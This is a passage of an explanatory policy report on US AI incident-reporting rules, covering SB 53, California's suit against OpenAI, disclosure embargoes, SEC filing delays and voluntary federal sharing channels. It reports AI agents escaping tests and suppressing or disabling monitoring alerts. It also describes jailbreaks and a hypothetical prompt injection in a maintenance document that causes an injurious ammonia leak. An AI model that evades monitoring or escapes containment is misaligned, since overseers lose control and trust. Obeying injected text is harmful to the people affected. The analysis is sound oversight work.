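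State offices can warn people without sharing the reports themselves. Cal OES pays for California's public bodies to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network through which governments exchange warnings about cyber threats. The California Legislature has instructed Cal OES's cybersecurity center to develop a document on AI cybersecurity collaboration by 1 January 2027. The document could give developers a voluntary way to tell the state about flaws that SB 53 doesn't require them to report.

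### California's subpoenas and suit against OpenAI

The state learned more about OpenAI's escaped agents through an investigation than SB 53 required the company to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI after several incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He did not need to show that a critical safety incident had occurred, because the Attorney General has general powers to investigate possible violations of state law.

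On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older than SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The second lets public officials act against a public nuisance, broadly, something that endangers or obstructs a whole community. States have used nuisance law against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

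Neither theory depends on SB 53's four categories or requires a bodily injury. First, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising closely monitored tests in secure environments while it tested dangerous models in a flawed one. Second, it argues that the company's tests put any computer connected to the internet at risk.

The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

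The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without those details. The opening of the complaint doesn't define a loss of control, so the count could include anything from a brief connection to the internet to an attack on another company. If none of the 80 incidents injured anyone, OpenAI had no duty to report them under SB 53's loss-of-control category. Some could still have met the separate conditions for reporting a model that deceives its developer. Outsiders can't check this, and Cal OES has no power to make OpenAI show why each incident didn't have to be reported.

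One disclosure cited in the suit comes close to that deception category. In early October, OpenAI said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An agent that hides an alert from staff may well be deceiving its developer to subvert its monitoring, but one that openly switches off a monitor defeats a control without necessarily deceiving anyone. The developer would also have to decide whether the conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

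OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face intrusion, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company also said it had notified affected organizations and would continue to work with the Attorney General.

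Both sides could be largely right about how open OpenAI has been. Its August reports contained far more than the four items on Cal OES's form, but they mainly concerned one intrusion, and the state says it can't get comparable information about the other intrusions. The state's allegations are unproven so far. It makes them in its complaint "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it believes them to be true but has not yet established them.

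The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual customers. Bonta also wants OpenAI to repay money that others lost and give up profits from the practices he challenges.

A court order to change those practices would matter more than the money. For example, it could make OpenAI tell the state whenever an agent escapes from a test, which SB 53 does not require. But the order would apply only to OpenAI. Anthropic and Meta, whose models have also entered other organizations' systems, would still have to report only the incidents that fit SB 53's four categories.

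## Reporting deadlines against disclosure embargoes

An embargo on disclosing a flaw can last weeks or months, while a reporting law may give the developer only hours or days to report an incident. Embargoes and reporting deadlines conflict less often than one might expect, because most reporting duties begin only after an event such as an attack, and many of the reports are confidential.

No US law requires a report in the privately reported jailbreak case, so the developer and the researcher can stay silent for as long as they both want. But if a criminal finds the same method during the embargo and uses it to injure someone or steal data, a reporting deadline may pass before the flaw is fixed. Secrecy is less useful once an attacker knows the method, but it can still keep others from learning it.

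### How long developers ask finders to stay silent

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a fixed embargo in its current security terms. In its May 2026 bug bounty terms, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell anyone else that a vulnerability even exists until they have written confirmation from the company. It promises to acknowledge reports within three business days but sets no deadline for that confirmation.

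OpenAI (2025) asks people who report flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and agrees a publication schedule with them afterwards. Its 2023 bounty terms were more specific, with a target of authorizing release within 90 days of receiving a report (SiliconANGLE, 2023). When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, it leaves the disclosure timeline "open-ended by default" (OpenAI, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, 2025).

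If the developer can't fully fix a flaw that is under an open-ended embargo, someone has to decide when the remaining risk is low enough to publish. OpenAI's policy refers to a "sufficient mitigation" but doesn't define the term.

Both companies exclude jailbreaks from these security terms. Anthropic takes jailbreak reports at a separate email address. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and handles them in private campaigns. One of these, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety without triggering moderation. A nondisclosure agreement covered the prompts, the model's answers, the findings and all communications. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward.

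### Confidential reports and public ones

Any attacker can read a public filing about an incident, whereas a confidential report goes to only a few officials. The table compares the main US incident reports, treating CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule as if it were in force.

| Report | Who receives it | Must it describe the flaw? | Can it wait for a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident (California, New York, Illinois) | State offices | Not expressly | No |
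| CIRCIA | CISA | Yes, as far as the company knows | No |
| Part 500 | New York Department of Financial Services | If the Department asks | No |
| 36-hour bank rule | The bank's federal regulator | No | No |
| State breach notice | The people affected and state offices | In general terms at most | Sometimes, in California |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The public | Not in detail that would impede the response | Only if the US Attorney General allows it |

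A developer can usually file the first four reports on time without making the flaw public, so most conflicts involve a breach notice or an 8-K.

A promise to keep a finder's report private does not excuse a developer from a legal duty to report an incident, and the developer can normally report it without handing over the finder's own report. OpenAI tells finders that it won't disclose their reports outside the company and "relevant partners", and its policy doesn't mention regulators. Anthropic's terms are less restrictive, allowing the company to share details with third parties as needed to address the flaw. Anthropic keeps the finder's name private unless the law requires otherwise.

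### Risks of telling an agency

Hackers also breach government agencies. In January 2024 an intruder spent up to three days in a CISA system that held chemical plants' security vulnerability assessments. CISA (2024) found no evidence that the intruder had copied anything, but warned companies that the intruder might have had access to the documents. In May and June 2026 hackers reached servers of the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal, state and local officials use to share intelligence. According to SC Media's *DHS investigating breach of intelligence sharing platform* (2026), the extent of the loss was unclear.

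In the latest case, FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives banks' suspicious activity reports, took some systems offline in November 2026 after an intrusion. Investigators had no evidence that the database holding these reports was breached, according to Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*. In the three cases, no one is known to have used a stolen report against the company that filed it, but a store of unfixed flaws would still be an attractive target.

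Someone who stole an SB 53 report would usually learn little from it, because the developer can leave out the method of attack. Leaving out the method is harder when the incident is a model deceiving its developer, because the report must give the reasons the incident qualifies, and these may include how the model got past its monitoring. CIRCIA reports would be even more sensitive, because they would have to describe the vulnerability. The legal protections for these reports don't stop hackers from stealing them.

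Each time Cal OES shares a report, the risk grows because another network holds a copy, and the developer can't veto the transfer. A developer that has to mention an unfixed flaw should therefore state clearly that it is unfixed, so that Cal OES knows this before sharing the report.

### Delaying an SEC filing

A public company that must file an 8-K about a material incident can avoid exposing an unfixed flaw by leaving out technical detail or asking to delay the filing.

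The SEC's instructions, quoted by the Department of Justice (2023), let a company omit technical information about "potential system vulnerabilities" if the detail would impede its response. For example, a developer could say that an attacker had manipulated its AI agent without including the attacker's text. However, the exception covers only the filing company's own response, so a developer that has already fixed its model can't easily use it to protect a competitor that hasn't. Investors seldom need a working attack to understand what an incident may cost, which makes this gap less serious.

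A delay requires the US Attorney General to determine that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. If a developer found an incident material on Monday 1 March 2027, its 8-K would be due on Friday 5 March. With the longest delays available, the date would move as follows:

1. The first delay could last up to 30 days, until 4 April.
2. A second could add up to 30 days, until 4 May, if disclosure still posed such a risk.
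3. In extraordinary circumstances, a third could add up to 60 days, until 3 July, but only on national security grounds.
4. After that, the SEC itself could grant more time.

In deciding whether to allow a delay, the Department of Justice asks whether disclosing the incident would be dangerous, not whether the incident itself was. It expects most companies to be able to describe an incident safely in general terms. One of the few exceptions it recognizes is an attack using a technique that has no well-known mitigation, if disclosure could lead to more incidents. An unfixed prompt injection that works on many companies' products could well qualify. The delay may cover only some of the information, so a company might have to disclose when an attack happened but not how.

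The company must go to the FBI, directly or through another agency, and the Attorney General must act within the four business days the company has to file. A pending request does not extend the deadline, according to SEC staff guidance reported by Skadden (2023). The FBI processes only requests made immediately after a company decides it must disclose, according to *Cyber Incident Reporting Guidance*, published by the law firm Wiley. The Department of Justice therefore advises companies to make contact well before they finish assessing materiality.

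### How often companies have received a delay

There is no public total of delayed disclosures. In June 2024 Matthew Olsen, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, said it had delayed disclosures "on a number of occasions". Ervine (2024) noted in *Cybersecurity* that he gave no figure. At least two companies have said in their filings that they received a delay.

The Justice Department determined on 9 May and again on 5 June 2024 that AT&T could delay disclosing a theft of its customers' data from Snowflake, a cloud provider. AT&T reported both determinations in its 8-K of 12 July, which Senator Chuck Grassley quotes in a letter to the department. In a statement quoted by Krebs on Security (2024), the FBI said the parties had shared threat intelligence during the delays to support its investigation and AT&T's response. AT&T announced the theft 64 days after the first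 determination.

The F5 case is closer to an embargo. Thieves had stolen source code for the company's BIG-IP products, which manage network traffic. On 12 September 2025, the Justice Department approved a delay in public disclosure, according to F5 (2025), and the company disclosed the theft in October. Lowenstein (2025) reported that F5's security update that month covered 44 newly listed vulnerabilities and that internet scans had found more than 260,000 exposed F5 systems. An announcement in September could have drawn attackers to products that F5 had not finished repairing, although F5 did not give this reason for the delay in its filing.

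### Police delays and amended reports

California and New York let a company postpone breach notices if the police determine that notifying people would impede a criminal investigation. Neither state sets a maximum delay. The company can't make the determination itself, and an unfixed flaw is not enough to justify a delay.

California comes closer to accommodating an embargo because it gives businesses extra time to restore their systems, and blocking a prompt injection is arguably part of restoring a system's integrity. New York no longer allows this extra time. In the data leak by prompt injection, the business had to notify 400 New Yorkers by 15 April 2026. If the model's developer had needed until May to block the attack, the business would have had to send the notices before the flaw was fixed.

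The business could have protected itself by switching off the assistant. The developer's other customers would have been in more danger, because someone who read that an email assistant had leaked Social Security numbers might send hidden instructions to other companies that use it.

SB 53 has no provision for delaying an incident report, but a developer can amend its first report to explain the cause once it has a fix. The amendment provision, in the text on Counsel Stack, covers facts discovered later, so a developer could not use it to withhold any of the four required items it already knew. The method of attack is not one of those items, so this limit should rarely matter.

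### One flaw in three developers' models

Suppose a researcher finds a passage of text that makes AI agents from three developers, A, B and C, obey a stranger. The researcher reports it to all three on 1 March 2027, and everyone agrees to say nothing until 1 June. Developer A is a public company whose agents control refrigeration in food warehouses.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 5 April, A learns that an attacker hid the passage in a maintenance document. The agent at one warehouse followed it and caused an ammonia leak that injured a worker. This is probably a loss of control causing bodily injury, so A must report it to three states. The agent ran on A's servers, so the hijacking was also a cybersecurity incident at A. On 7 April, after several large customers suspend their contracts, A decides that the incident is material. B and C have the same flaw but have had no incident, so they have nothing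 to report.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 April | A learns of the injury |
| 8 April | A's reports to New York and Illinois are due |
| 13 April | A's 8-K is due |
| 20 April | A's report to California is due |
| 30 April | B and C finish their fixes |
| 1 June | The embargo ends |

A's reports to the states pose little risk to B and C, because A can leave out the passage and the public can't request the reports. The 8-K is riskier. If A wrote in it that an attacker had hidden instructions in a maintenance document, other attackers would have 17 days to try the same method on B's and C's agents before those companies finished their fixes.

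A could instead write that an outsider had caused one of its agents to act unsafely at a customer's site, and describe the injury and the suspended contracts. Investors would have the main facts. Skilled attackers might still guess that the cause was a prompt injection, but they would have to find one that worked. A couldn't be so vague that it misled investors, for instance by implying that it had fixed the flaw when it hadn't.

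A could also ask for a delay. The exception for techniques without a known mitigation suits this case because one of its criteria is whether disclosure could lead to more incidents, including at other companies. A first delay of 30 days would move the filing to 13 May, after B and C had finished. A is unlikely to get the delay unless it contacts the FBI on 5 April or very soon afterwards.

None of the reporting laws requires anyone to tell B and C that attackers are now using the flaw. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could do this with A's agreement, and could put the notices in a safer order:

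1. On 5 April it warns B and C that someone has exploited the flaw.
2. By 8 April A files its first state reports, leaving out the passage and noting that other developers are still exposed.
3. Before 13 April B and C add temporary protections, such as requiring a person to approve anything an agent does because of an outside document.
4. On 13 April A files its 8-K, after asking the coordinator to check the draft for technical clues. The coordinator can't ask A to leave out anything material.
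5. Once B and C have finished their fixes, the researcher publishes the details.

The early warning also carries a risk, because news of the incident could move A's share price. The coordinator should first get B and C to agree to keep the information confidential, then tell them only what they need to protect their customers.

Developers don't yet routinely coordinate like this. After Irregular told four of them about a single issue in July 2026, they disclosed it separately. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) had already proposed shared infrastructure to pass a flaw report to everyone it might affect, along with standard report forms and legal protection for researchers. The newer *FLARE-AI* proposal develops the common form, but somebody would still have to send it to B and C for it to help them.

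Finders can fill part of the gap themselves. Anthropic's terms leave researchers free to report similar vulnerabilities to other organizations. If A used the same terms, the researcher could tell B about the flaw in B's model, but could not mention that it also worked on A's until A confirmed in writing. OpenAI reserves more freedom when it is the finder. Its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* allows it, in certain circumstances, to tell third parties or the public about a flaw without the vendor's consent.

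### Whether a finder can tell a state office

A finder's secrecy terms matter most if the finder learns that someone has used the flaw to hurt a person and suspects that the developer has not reported it to the state.

Anthropic's ban on telling "a third party" contains no exception for government offices, so read literally, it covers Cal OES. A researcher who broke it could lose the safe harbor, Anthropic's promise not to take legal action over research that follows its policy. The researcher could reduce this risk by reporting the injury but not the flaw. If the injury was in the news, the researcher could describe it to Cal OES without revealing any research findings.

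The position of someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak is less clear. The bounty's terms put jailbreaks out of scope, so the researcher can argue that the secrecy clause doesn't apply, but then the safe harbor might not apply either.

Other laws limit secrecy agreements. An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from trade secret claims if they tell a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. Neither clearly helps a researcher who wants to warn a state about a dangerous flaw when the developer has broken no law. SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside researchers.

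A nondisclosure agreement like the one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 program covers communications as well as findings. This is a problem because the emails between a finder and a developer may be the best evidence of when the developer learned of an injury and its reporting period began. A state could subpoena the emails, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

Security researchers have objected to such terms for years. When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget's Culafi that the program's nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted". She argued that the public should know about serious flaws that a company chooses not to fix.

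Her argument is weaker for a universal jailbreak that gives help with biological weapons, since publishing it could do more harm than leaving people uninformed. That risk is a good reason to withhold the method from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a state office that can receive it in confidence. A developer could remove most of the uncertainty by explicitly allowing confidential reports to government agencies in its terms. It might reasonably ask the finder to notify it at the same time and to leave out the working attack unless the agency needs it.

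## Voluntary federal channels, 2015 to 2026

A developer or researcher can tell the federal government about a model flaw even when no law requires a report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't require anyone to share information, but it provides the main legal protection for those who do. Before Congress passed it, companies often kept the details of attacks to themselves for fear of lawsuits. The Act covers weaknesses as well as attacks, so it can apply to flaws that the mandatory laws miss.

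### Whether a jailbreak is a cyber threat indicator

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", such as a filter rule that blocks an attack. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code, an indicator is information needed to describe or identify any of several things, including:

- a security vulnerability
- a method of defeating a security control or exploiting a vulnerability
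- a method of getting a legitimate user to help defeat a security control unwittingly
- the actual or potential harm from an incident, including a description of the stolen information

Only the last of these requires an incident. A prompt injection fits the list easily because it exploits a weakness in an assistant to reach data the assistant should protect.

A jailbreak is harder to classify. A "security control" protects an information system, or the information in it, against unauthorized efforts to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition doesn't require the protected system to be the developer's own, so a filter that stops a model from writing malware arguably qualifies, and a jailbreak that gives help with hacking is probably an indicator. A jailbreak that gives help only with biological weapons, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, probably isn't,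 because the filter it defeats protects people rather than computers.

The table applies the definition to the six test cases.

| Test case | Could a report contain a cyber threat indicator? |
|---|---|
| Privately reported jailbreak | Probably, if it helps with hacking |
| Jailbreak used by criminals | Yes, at least the methods the gang used against its victims |
| Data leak by prompt injection | Yes |
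| Stolen weights | Yes, including how the intruders got in and what they took |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Yes for any software vulnerabilities the model found; doubtful for the ability itself |
| Model escaping a test | Yes, including the gap in the isolation |

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but would still update them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He gave the example of distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of another company's model without permission.

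### Protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and records requests

The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private entity for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the Act. Individuals count as private entities, so an independent researcher can use this protection.

To qualify for the protection, the sender must first remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, which for a jailbreak may mean editing chat logs. It must also normally send electronic reports to the government through the Department of Homeland Security's intake process, by email, web form or automated feed, though a regulated company can report a threat to its own federal regulator. A developer that instead emailed a jailbreak to a White House official could lose the protection.

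The Act protects the sharing of a flaw but not the method used to find it, so a researcher who broke into a server could still face charges for the break-in. The Act also preserves private contracts, which creates a problem for a researcher who has signed a developer's nondisclosure agreement. The researcher could argue that the Act bars any lawsuit over the report, but the developer could reply that it is only enforcing a contract.

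Companies can exchange indicators without violating antitrust law, but only to help deal with a "cybersecurity threat". As in CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule, that term excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. The exemption would therefore probably not apply if two developers compared ways of making a chatbot swear, but it probably would if they compared a jailbreak that produces working malware, since the malware threatens other people's computers. An agreement to delay both companies' next models until they had blocked the jailbreak would be riskier, because it goes well beyond exchanging information.

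Indicators sent to the government are exempt from federal, state and local public records laws, according to the text on govinfo. Sending one doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Governments can use an indicator to inform new cybersecurity regulations but not to regulate anyone's lawful activities, and SB 53 has no comparable limit.

A confidential report can still reach several agencies. Agencies must share indicators from the automated feed in real time with all the "appropriate Federal entities", which include the Departments of Defense, Justice and Energy. They may delay sharing only under controls that the heads of all those entities have agreed on. A developer reporting an unfixed flaw might therefore describe it without including the working attack.

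### In force until 11 December 2026

As of early December 2026 the Act is in force, but it will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its recent history is untidy:

1. On 30 September 2025 its original ten-year term ended, and it lapsed.
2. On 12 November Congress extended it through 30 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
3. On 3 February 2026, after a gap of a few days, a funding law extended it through 30 September, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*.
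4. In September a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

The February renewal was retroactive to the original expiration, according to Brown, a lawyer at Wiley Rein. Companies that shared indicators during the 2025 lapse therefore got their protection back, but they couldn't have counted on this at the time.

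The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, and the Senate version would not. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to adopt the House's position. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will support a long renewal only if it comes with limits on government pressure over online speech, a dispute unrelated to AI.

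If the Act lapses on 11 December, information that companies shared before then will stay protected, but new reports will not be. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that private exchanges of threat information could collapse without the Act, although the government's automated sharing system might survive because part of its legal basis predates the Act. The effects since 2025 have been milder. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting.

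### CISA's playbook and the promised AI center

In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to sharing information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It lists what to include in a report and explains what CISA may do next, such as warning other companies or working with the maker of an affected product. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary, and its legal protection comes from the 2015 Act. Because the playbook focuses on cybersecurity, it suits reports of a prompt injection or a tampered model better than reports of a jailbreak that helps someone make a pathogen.

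CISA wrote the playbook mainly for the companies and agencies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. A researcher outside that group can report a vulnerability through CISA's ordinary disclosure process, in which the agency contacts the maker and coordinates publication. If the maker doesn't respond, CISA may publish after 45 days. The threat of publication is better suited to software flaws that the maker can patch than to jailbreaks that it can't fix.

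The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and utilities already have such centers, which collect members' reports and send out warnings. As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the AI center was operating.

In July 2026 the White House said it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A separate White House AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the task force had 120 days to do its work and had commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability".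 If the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, they end in mid-February 2027.

On 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These reports would come from the victims of attacks, not from AI developers. CISA has more experience of taking such reports than any other agency, but it has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

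The government can also find flaws by testing models itself. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a summer 2026 framework under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. In the dangerous-capability case, federal testers could discover the model's hacking ability without the developer filing any report.

### The White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum

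On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and a team to check them, and to have an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

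Under the accord, the internal team and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which must see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, but they need not discuss any particular flaw at these meetings. In December the companies set dates for five commitments, among them hiring an auditor by 31 December 2026 and having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. None of the five involves reporting flaws to the government, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

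The industry's own arrangement is closer to a reporting system for model flaws. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern" in frontier AI. The agreement can cover a jailbreak that helps with biological weapons or a dangerous capability found in testing, neither of which fits the 2015 Act well. But the members share this information with one another, so the government may never receive it.

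### Voluntary and mandatory reports compared

| | Voluntary | Mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Any flaw or near miss the sender chooses to report | Mostly events that have already done harm |
| Deadline | None | Usually between 24 hours and 30 days |
| Content | Whatever the sender chooses | A legal minimum, only four items under SB 53 |
| Count for AI model flaws | None published | First California figures due from 1 January 2027 |

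The speed of voluntary disclosure varies widely. Anthropic notified victims of the 2025 espionage campaign within about ten days, while the four developers that heard from Irregular disclosed the same problem up to seven weeks apart. A deadline would have helped with Irregular's finding only if a law had made the problem reportable.

Voluntary reports can also be more candid, because engineers can explain a problem without first deciding whether it meets a legal definition. OpenAI's August account of the Hugging Face intrusion is an example, though the company chose what to include.

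A jailbreak of Fable 5 led to export controls in June, so developers also have reason to fear how the government might react. If someone had submitted that jailbreak as an indicator under the 2015 Act, Anthropic could have argued that the government couldn't use it to regulate the company's lawful business. The government might have replied that the Act lets it use indicators to prevent a specific threat of serious harm. Developers deciding whether to voluntarily report a jailbreak can't be sure which argument would win.

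The available figures suggest that companies' interest in voluntary sharing can fade. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated program had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Most of these indicators were technical details such as malicious internet addresses, so the fall is little evidence of companies' willingness to report model flaws, but it is still a poor sign for a system that depends on goodwill. By contrast, California's breach law had by June 2025 produced notices of more than 240 large breaches that year.

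### Federal guidance as a substitute for state reports

The state frontier AI laws let a federal standard replace state reporting if it meets the conditions described earlier. In California, Cal OES may designate a federal guidance document as that standard, even if following the guidance is otherwise voluntary.

The designation would make that federal guidance binding on any developer that declared to Cal OES its intent to follow it. A developer that then failed to meet the guidance's standards would violate SB 53, and a large developer could face the usual penalty.

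None of the voluntary arrangements above looks suitable:

- The 2015 Act protects reports but sets no standard for when a developer must make one.
- CISA's playbook deals with cybersecurity, and has no deadline equivalent to California's 15 days.
- The White House accord has companies report to their own boards.

The October 2026 federal guidance on control near-misses is more relevant and covers some events that California's definition leaves out. But to replace California's rule, it would have to be at least as strict across all four categories of critical safety incident. Guidance about uncontrolled agents would not obviously cover a person who uses a model to make a biological weapon.

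As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have designated a federal substitute. New York and Illinois have had little reason to hurry, since their reporting duties begin only in January 2027.

If the states designate a federal standard, New York will still get copies of the federal reports, but California's law does not require the standard to include reports to the state. Cal OES could therefore receive fewer reports, and its annual figures could fall even if the number of incidents did not.
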